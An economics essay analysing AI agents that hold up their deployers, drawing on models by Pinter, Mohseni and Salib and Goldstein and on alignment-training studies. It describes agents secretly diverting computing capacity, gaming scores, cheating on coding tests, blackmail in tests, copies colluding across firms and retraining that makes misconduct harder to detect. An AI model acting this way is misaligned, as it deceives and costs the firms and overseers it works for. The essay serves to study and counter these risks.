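Hanson lists uniqueness and the ability to coordinate among the things that make agents harder to manage. Copying makes an agent less unique, which should reduce its rents, but copies may coordinate more easily.

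### Why an agent might stop by itself

An agent may take less than its deployer would tolerate because it also values its assigned work. The agent in Pinter's model, for example, values the firm's expected profit as well as the score it earns by diverting computing capacity to an unauthorised task.

The score doesn't have to reflect anything like a human desire. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the losses from delegating work to AI agents to incomplete instructions, hidden actions and information the principal never sees, rather than to the agent's own interests. In one of its examples, an agent told to resolve tickets quickly closes them unresolved. In Pinter's terms, the score would be the number of closed tickets.

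If *b* is the amount of capacity the agent diverts, it diverts more until

*m* × Π*ₐ* = ψ ÷ (*b*₀ + *b*)

The left side is the cost of diverting another unit. Π*ₐ* is the profit that the unit would have earned in useful work, and *m* is the fraction of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for disasters that affect the whole economy. The right side is the gain in the agent's score. The weight ψ measures how much the agent values the score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly the gain shrinks as the agent diverts more. If diverting even the first unit would cost more than it gained, the agent diverts nothing, so an agent can have an unwanted goal without acting on it. An agent that placed no value on profit would divert everything.

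The more capacity agents divert, the more they lose by diverting another unit, because useful capacity becomes scarcer and each remaining unit earns more. Falling wages add to this effect. If agents throughout the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees. Pinter assumes a fixed workforce, so wages fall until everybody has a job. Cheaper labour makes useful AI work more profitable, so agents lose more by diverting capacity.

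Wages have a fairly small effect in Pinter's illustrative economy. If diversion rises from 3 to 20 percent of capacity, the profit from another unit of useful work rises by about 17 percent, or about 14 percent if wages stay the same. A single firm is too small to affect wages, so if only its own agent diverted more, the firm's profit from another unit of useful work would rise by only about 14 percent.

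Pinter's results on automation also suggest that the value of useful work limits diversion more than wages do. In one example, the share of tasks that require people falls from 65 to 55 percent. Wages then restrain diversion less, but it still drops from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of capacity because AI has become more useful to the firms. The example holds AI capacity fixed, and firms that bought more could lose some of this benefit.

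### Why high diversion can sustain itself

Diversion can also harm other firms, for example when agents break into systems that many companies share. In Pinter's model, total diversion *X* causes a loss to the whole economy with probability

*q* = 1 − *e*^(−ξ*X*)

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If the loss occurs, firms keep only a fraction ρ of their income. The fraction they expect to keep is therefore

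*m* = 1 − *q* + ρ*q*

A coding agent that passes a test today keeps its credit even if the firm's income collapses tomorrow, so the firm's loss doesn't reduce the agent's score. When agents expect a lot of diversion elsewhere, they expect their own firm's profit to be worth less, which gives them more reason to divert capacity themselves. The same agents in the same economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion, as in Pinter's example.

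| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Probability of the common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Fraction of profit that firms expect to keep | 86% | 2.3% |
| Profit from another unit of useful work, before the loss | 0.205 | 1.05 |
| The same profit, allowing for the loss | 0.176 | 0.024 |
| Score gained from another unit of diversion | 0.176 | 0.024 |

With high diversion, another unit of useful work would earn the firm five times as much, but the firm expects to keep almost none of it. The last two rows are equal in both columns, so no agent has a reason to change its behaviour. They are also equal at 35 percent diversion, but that outcome is unstable because a small change in agents' expectations would move them towards one of the other two outcomes.

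The example depends on a common loss that destroys 99 percent of output. If the probability of that loss did not depend on diversion, only one outcome would be possible. The low-diversion outcome is also fragile with these figures. If agents valued the score about 18 percent more, only the high-diversion outcome would remain.

To find more realistic figures, Pinter asked four AI models to act as outside assessors of 10,000 hypothetical software firms over a year. Each model gave three assessments, estimating how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10 percent, and how much income would survive it. Each of the twelve central assessments led to a single outcome, with agents diverting between 1.01 and 6.63 percent of capacity and a probability of common loss between 0.10 and 1.33 percent.

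This is weak evidence that real diversion is low because, as Pinter acknowledges, the low diversion was largely an input. The AI models had estimated diversion at about 1 to 6.5 percent, and common risk raised those estimates by at most 0.126 percentage points. The exercise is more informative about the feedback from common risk, which is small unless the risks are much larger than the models' central estimates. In two of the models' 36 more detailed scenarios, the probability of a common loss was about 68 and 83 percent.

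Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms. Copies of an agent might in effect act as one if they coordinated. The controller would weigh two effects, either of which can be larger. Useful work raises the wages its firms have to pay, which is a reason to divert more, but diversion endangers the income of all its firms, which is a reason to divert less.

In Pinter's model, no one decides whether to replace the agent, and the paper leaves competition between AI providers to future work. The agent would therefore take the same amount whether it was easy or hard to replace, so this isn't hold-up. It isn't an ordinary information rent either, because the owner already knows the agent's preferences.

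Adding a replacement decision would give the agent two limits, its own regard for the firm's profit and the firm's cost of replacing it. Suppose the customer-service agent values the firm's profit enough to stop at $8,000 a month. Cutting the replacement cost from $20,000 to $12,000 would then make no difference. If the agent would otherwise take $30,000, the same cut would matter, either because the agent held back to avoid replacement or because the firm replaced it.

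### What people could keep if an AI did not care about them

Mohseni asks when people would be better off than they were before AI, even if the AI placed no value on human welfare. The model treats humanity as one party and all AI systems as the other.

How much an AI agent can take depends on the difference between a party's disagreement point and its no-interaction baseline. The disagreement point is what the party would get if cooperation stopped now. The baseline is what it would have if the two parties had never met. Bargaining protects people only from falling below their disagreement point, which may be worse than their baseline. For example, they could lose land or energy to the AI if cooperation broke down. As with the French maintenance workers, this matters even if nobody makes an offer or a threat, as long as each side's disagreement point influences how they divide the gains.

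In the model, humans receive a share *x* of the world's resources and the AI keeps the rest. With human help, the AI produces κ(1 − *x*), where κ is its capability. Without human help, it could keep all the resources but would use them less productively, and would produce only κθ. The fraction θ measures its independence from people. An uncaring AI gains from cooperation only if

κ(1 − *x*) > κθ, which means *x* < 1 − θ

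Humans, for their part, need more than *x*ₕ, the share that would make them as well off as they were before AI. An arrangement can benefit both sides only if

θ < 1 − *x*ₕ

This assumes that *x*ₕ is also enough to sustain the labour and institutions the AI relies on. If those need a larger share, that share replaces *x*ₕ.

Suppose AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a third of them to be as well off as before. If the AI could produce half as much without people as with them, it would give up as much as half of the resources to keep their help, so both sides could gain. If it could produce 80 percent as much, it would give up at most a fifth, and people would be worse off than before AI.

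Capability appears on both sides of the first condition and cancels out, so the condition depends on how well the AI could manage without people. To that extent, Mohseni's result agrees with Hanson's view that a smarter agent isn't necessarily a worse one.

People may not gain from cooperating with an AI even when both sides could. Suppose the AI depends completely on humans but has nearly all the bargaining power, and people would lose half of their former welfare if cooperation stopped. The AI would then need to leave them with only about half of that welfare, unless it had to give them more to keep them working. Mohseni tested thousands of combinations of figures. The condition for mutual gain held in 62.3 percent of them, but people came out ahead with an uncaring AI in only 36.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of probability.

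People would have more leverage if they could impose costs on the AI when cooperation failed. If these costs equaled a tenth of the most the AI could produce, the AI would concede as much as another tenth of the resources to avoid them. If the threatened costs were large enough, even an AI that needed nobody might leave people better off than before, but it would then do better in a world without people.

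Mohseni predicts that people will lose their leverage, assuming that AI will depend less on them, bargain more effectively and lose less from their resistance as it becomes more capable. The prediction would fail if new kinds of work for people kept AI dependent on them. It also requires that the AI want resources people have, because otherwise people would lose nothing when cooperation ended. Mohseni mostly treats AI systems as a single party. If several AIs competed for human help, people could receive a share as high as 1 − θ, although Mohseni adds that copies of one AI model may bargain as a single party.

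### One firm instead of all humanity

Mohseni's distinction between the two benchmarks applies well to a single firm. Suppose the firm in the customer-service example had its own staff before it had an agent, and they provided a service worth $85,000 a month after costs. The firm then moved those people to other jobs and built its work around the agent. If the agent takes $19,000 a month, the firm is left with $81,000, $4,000 less than before. It will still keep the agent, because switching to another one would leave it with only $80,000, and rebuilding the old department would be even more expensive.

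The agent's independence is harder to apply here, because Mohseni is writing about AI that might eventually run its own supply chains, while a customer-service agent depends on its deployer for computers and electricity. Its independence, θ, is close to zero and may stay there however capable it becomes. Its leverage comes from the firm's poor alternatives. If both sides value every dollar equally, Mohseni's bargaining rule would give an agent with half the bargaining power $10,000 of the $20,000, and an agent with nearly all the power nearly all of the money.

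A firm also has options that humanity as a whole would lack. It can buy an agent from another developer, or go to court or the police if somebody else's agent harms it. Its losses are also limited, since at worst it can close the service and do something else.

A single firm may, however, be weaker than humanity in one respect. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, they will undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Suppose 1,000 firms of the same size run copies of one agent, whose goal concerns what all the copies achieve together. A firm that deleted its copies would remove only a thousandth of the agent's resources, so threatening to do so would give it little bargaining power. The firms would have to act together to make the threat serious. This assumes that copies working for different firms would pursue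 a common goal. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that agents can cooperate within one company's tests, but it doesn't show that they would do so across firms.

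## Which remedies for hold-up still work?

Owning an AI agent does not stop it from capturing part of a quasi-rent, because the owner still depends on the agent's knowledge and effort. Klein and colleagues described several alternatives to ownership, most of which make cheating expensive. This is difficult with an agent that has no money and has signed no contract. But a deployer can try to change its agent's goals, which firms cannot do with their suppliers.

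### Long-term contracts and penalties

A long-term contract protects an investment by fixing the terms in advance. If publisher B had to pay $5,500 a day for the life of the printing press, and a court would enforce this, the owner could safely install the press. This works only if the parties can describe what they want, prove a breach and collect from whoever committed it.

Even large companies find it hard to protect themselves through contracts. In the 1970s Westinghouse, which built nuclear reactors, cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the courts still had not decided the lawsuits, and customers who had settled received much less than their contracts promised. Fisher Body's 1919 contract barred it from charging General Motors more than it charged other carmakers, or more than the average market price, and sent price disputes to arbitration. According to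 Klein and colleagues' disputed account, General Motors still found the arrangement intolerable.

An AI agent is not a party to any contract, so its deployer has to rely on instructions and training instead. The firm option in Yao and colleagues' experiment protected AI sellers because the buyer could not depart from it, but an agent can divert computing time without changing any terms. The deployer also cannot fine an agent that has no money. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, add that threats do little to deter an AI with unwanted goals if it already expects its owner to shut it down.

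A long contract with the agent's vendor can make hold-up by the agent worse. Suppose the customer-service firm agrees to a $72,000 cancellation fee in exchange for a lower price. Spread over 24 months, the fee adds $3,000 a month to the firm's cost of replacing the agent, and so to the amount the agent can visibly take.

### Bonds, premiums and reputation

Klein and colleagues thought that firms rely less on courts than on the fear of losing future business. A customer can strengthen that fear by paying a supplier more than it needs to stay in business. Suppose a supplier could gain $60,000 by cheating once, after which the customer would leave. If they expect to trade for another 24 months, a premium of just over $2,500 a month makes cheating unprofitable. With only 12 months left, the premium must exceed $5,000 a month. It must also be higher when cheating is hard to detect, since the supplier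 can then take more before the customer leaves.

Suppliers can also post a bond, something they would lose by cheating. The ice-cream chain Tastee-Freez made its franchisees buy all their soft-ice-cream equipment except one patented part, the feeder, which it rented to them for $1 a month. The equipment had little resale value without the feeder, so a franchisee who lost the franchise for cutting quality would also lose most of the money spent on equipment.

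A premium stops working when both sides know when the relationship will end. The supplier has nothing to lose in the last month, so it will cheat then. A customer who foresees this has no reason to pay a premium in the month before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first month. Klein and colleagues suggest that a third party could hold money in escrow. A supplier with a valuable brand name also has something to lose in its last deal, because cheating would reduce what it could sell the name for.

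An AI agent has no property to pledge and no brand name to sell. Its developer's reputation gives the developer a reason to train honest agents, but the agent may not care what its developer loses. The deployer could offer the agent a premium in kind, such as 500 processor-hours a month to use as it likes, as long as audits find nothing wrong. This would deter an agent only if it valued the future hours and believed that the deployer would keep its word. It would not deter an agent that was equally happy for a copy of itself to have those hours. AI agents also often have a known last period, because vendors announce retirement dates in advance. A deployer using this remedy would therefore have to watch its agent most closely in the final weeks.

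### A second source with different goals

A second supplier gives the investor an alternative if the first raises its price. Farrell and Gallini (1988) show in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* that even a monopolist may want its customers to have a second supplier. Suppose its product would be worth $10,000 a month to a customer for a year, but the customer must first spend $50,000 preparing to use it. Once the customer has spent this, the monopolist could charge nearly $10,000 a month, and the customer would lose almost the whole $50,000. A customer who foresees this will not buy. But if the monopolist licenses a competitor in advance, and competition will keep the price at $5,000 a month, the customer can expect the product to be worth $60,000 more than its price over the year. This exceeds the setup cost by $10,000, so the customer will buy. Farrell and Gallini find that such a commitment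 can raise the monopolist's profits when setup costs are large, but usually makes no difference when they are small.

The monopolist invites competition because it wants the customer's business, but an AI agent has no obvious reason to invite a rival, so the deployer must find a second agent. Suppose the customer-service firm spends $3,000 a month to keep a second agent connected to its systems. Its switching costs fall from $240,000 to $48,000, or from $10,000 to $2,000 a month. This lowers the monthly cost of replacing the first agent from $20,000 to $12,000. If the first agent was taking $18,000 a month and now takes just under $12,000, the firm gains about $3,000 a month after paying for the second agent.

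This assumes that the second agent would take nothing. If it would take $8,000 a month, the firm would again tolerate almost $20,000 from the first agent, and the $3,000 would be wasted. The second agent must therefore have different goals, which buying from another vendor does not guarantee. Two vendors may build their agents on the same model, and separately developed models may share faults. Kutasov and colleagues note that models from across the industry misbehaved in the blackmail tests. Pinter also raises the possibility that agents from competing providers could collude, which would make switching less effective. Before relying on a second agent, a deployer could give both agents the same tasks and the same opportunities to take something, then compare what they did.

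A second source also weakens the premium. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* notes that the buyer gains a valuable option, but the first supplier expects less future profit. If the supplier in the earlier example thought it had only an even chance of receiving the $2,500 a month, its expected gain from honesty would fall from $60,000 to $30,000, and the customer would have to double the premium to make up the difference.

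### Building less around the agent

The deployer can also make a smaller specific investment, so there is less to take. Klein and colleagues expected firms to do this to avoid being "locked in". This remedy works whatever the agent's goals are and doesn't require anyone to punish the agent.

The cost is the output that the firm gives up. Suppose the customer-service firm could connect its agent through standard tools that any agent can use, instead of rebuilding its workflows around one agent. The service would be worth $94,000 a month instead of $100,000, but replacement cost would be only $8,000 instead of $20,000. Leaving aside the difference in building costs, the firm's monthly gain would depend on how much the agent takes:

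| What the agent takes | Workflows built around the agent | Standard tools |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $94,000 |
| Half of the replacement cost | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Nearly all of the replacement cost | About $80,000 | About $86,000 |

The firm should hold back investment only if it expects the agent to take more than half of what it could take. If the agent turned out to be honest, holding back would cost the firm $6,000 a month with no benefit. Even when holding back protects the firm, it still harms the economy through underinvestment, which economists regard as the main harm from hold-up.

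A firm can build less around a particular agent by requiring a fixed format for its records, and it may give up very little by doing so. In Goyal and Ray's memory experiments, it made almost no difference which model had written the records if both models had to use a fixed format. Standard remedies do not directly limit what an agent takes unnoticed, but a firm that can stop using the agent has more reason to look for such losses.

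### Retraining the agent

A deployer that runs an open-weight model can retrain it, and developers can retrain their own agents for all their customers. If training reliably removed unwanted goals, the other remedies would be unnecessary. In an earlier example, retraining cost the equivalent of $1,000 a month, so the agent could take about that much before retraining became worthwhile. If each attempt had a one in four chance of working, the expected cost would be about $4,000 a month, and the deployer would also have to recognise when an attempt had worked.

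That may be hard. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on situations resembling their tests, its misconduct decreased on those tests but not on separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. For a locked-in deployer, this could be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the firm trained its agent to stop running $15,000 of unnecessary tests a month, and the agent began to divert computing time less conspicuously. The cost of replacing the agent limits only the losses the firm notices, so its losses could then exceed $20,000.

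Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that taught principles. Their collection of advice on ethical dilemmas worked well largely because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on the advice reduced misconduct to about 1 percent with the rewriting and to 19 percent without it. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the documents looked nothing like the test. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

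OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is less encouraging. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well when they could misbehave. It trained a second model on documents in which the AIs behave badly, and a third on neither. The first model did best and the second worst on multiple-choice questions close to the training material. But when the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for people's long-term interests, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples.

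The two companies' results are compatible. OpenAI's documents were mostly about particular choices, while Anthropic's also explained the character it wanted Claude to have. OpenAI left out ordinary safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Its good examples also helped on a version of the blackmail test. But a deployer can't assume that training on stories of good behaviour will change what an agent does at work.

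The result can also depend on what a model learned before the deployer obtained it. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical alignment training adopted different values because they had earlier learned from different documents. A deployer could therefore copy a training method that worked well elsewhere and still get an agent with different goals.

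### Paying for verification

Inspection alone cannot stop an agent from taking as much as it would cost the deployer to replace it. Verification can do more if it removes the agent's incentive to take anything. In Pinter's model, for example, hidden tests make it harder for the agent to earn its score without doing useful work, so it diverts less even if the firm could never replace it.

Pinter extends the model to let owners choose an intensity of verification, *s*. The agent's weight on the score becomes

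ψ(*s*) = ψ₀ × *e*^(−*s*)

where ψ₀ is the weight without verification, and the cost rises with *s*². One unit of verification reduces the weight to 37 percent of its original level. Two units reduce it to 14 percent but cost four times as much.

People would not necessarily be better off if every firm bought more verification. Agents everywhere would do more useful work, but this would raise wages and make that work less profitable, which would undo part of the improvement. A single firm ignores this effect. A small coordinated cut in verification would therefore raise welfare if diversion did not endanger other firms. If diversion did endanger them, verification would also protect them, and that benefit could be larger or smaller than the wage effect.

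Pinter finds a clearer gain if all firms shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification. They would have less capacity, but their agents would use a larger share of it for useful work, so useful output would stay about the same while diversion fell. The lower risk of a common loss would give agents still more reason to work for their firms. One firm acting alone would bear the full cost of the shift and receive little of this wider benefit, so the firms would need an agreement or a regulator.

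The model does not determine how much verification firms could buy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that AI work will keep getting cheaper while checking it remains limited by human experts' time, so firms will find it profitable to use agents whose work they cannot check. Experts may also become scarcer if agents do the routine work that used to train junior staff. Firms could use AI to check AI, as Anthropic does in Claude Code, where an automatic checker caught many more dangerous commands than people did. But a checker with the same blind spots as the agent will miss the same mistakes, so the checker, like a second source, needs to be substantially different from the agent.

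### Giving AI systems contract and property rights

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm that corporations already have. They want to prevent a catastrophic conflict between people and AIs of at least human ability, but such rights could also affect hold-up. At present, a deployer can break any promise to an agent, and an owner can confiscate whatever the agent earns. An agent that wants computing time therefore cannot rely on a bargain to get it, and may have no better option than taking it secretly.

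Suppose the customer-service agent secretly uses $15,000 of computing time a month during working hours, though overnight time that costs the firm only $4,000 would suit it just as well. If the firm and the agent could make an enforceable contract for the overnight time, the firm would save $11,000 a month. The firm would also know what it was paying and could compare this with other agents' terms. An agent with property could post a bond or pay a fine, so some of the older remedies would work again. Salib and Goldstein point out that penalties could also be proportionate to the offence, whereas AIs without rights have "nothing to lose".

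Their main argument is about why each side would keep such bargains. They model people and AIs as two players who can attack or leave each other alone. A player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Whatever the other does, each player does better by attacking, so both attack. Contract rights let them make small trades instead, with each player gaining 3 per trade. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than 5,000, so neither would have done better by attacking at the start.

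This calculation values a trade in the distant future as highly as one today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and think discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But discounting could overturn the result. If each trade were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000. The figures are only illustrative, but the same problem arises with the premium, since an agent that cares little about the future will prefer to take something now. Salib and Goldstein's evidence that trade discourages conflict comes from people. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Nobody knows whether AI agents would respond similarly.

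An agent that kept its bargains could still hold up the firm by bargaining openly. The peach pickers were free to make contracts, and they demanded nearly the whole quasi-rent. Rights might also strengthen the agent's bargaining position. If it had no alternatives and split the $20,000 replacement cost evenly with the firm, it would get $10,000 a month. If the right to make contracts let it earn $6,000 a month elsewhere, it would get that plus half of the remaining $14,000, or $13,000. A right to sue for harm could also make the agent more expensive to delete or retrain. An agent with an income might still take things secretly, as some well-paid employees do, so the firm would still need verification.

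Mohseni objects more broadly that trade cannot protect people once they lose their leverage over an AI, and that they would then stay as well off as they were before AI only if it cared about them. Salib and Goldstein accept that giving an AI rights would not restrain it if it needed nothing from people and had nothing to fear from them. But they expect trade to remain worthwhile long after AIs are better than people at every task, because a very capable AI that does a minor job itself gives up time for more valuable work. It might instead pay people to maintain its servers, for example. They concede that this could fail if the AI's work were limited by something people need to survive, such as energy.

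AIs with property could also buy more power, or spend their earnings on becoming harder to replace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to record how they used computing power, and the law could forbid them from investing in weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves, because copies acting together could remove the incentive to cooperate. But a deployer that runs many copies of one agent has already made the copies itself. If those copies bargained together, the deployer would be in the same position as the farmer facing the pickers' union.
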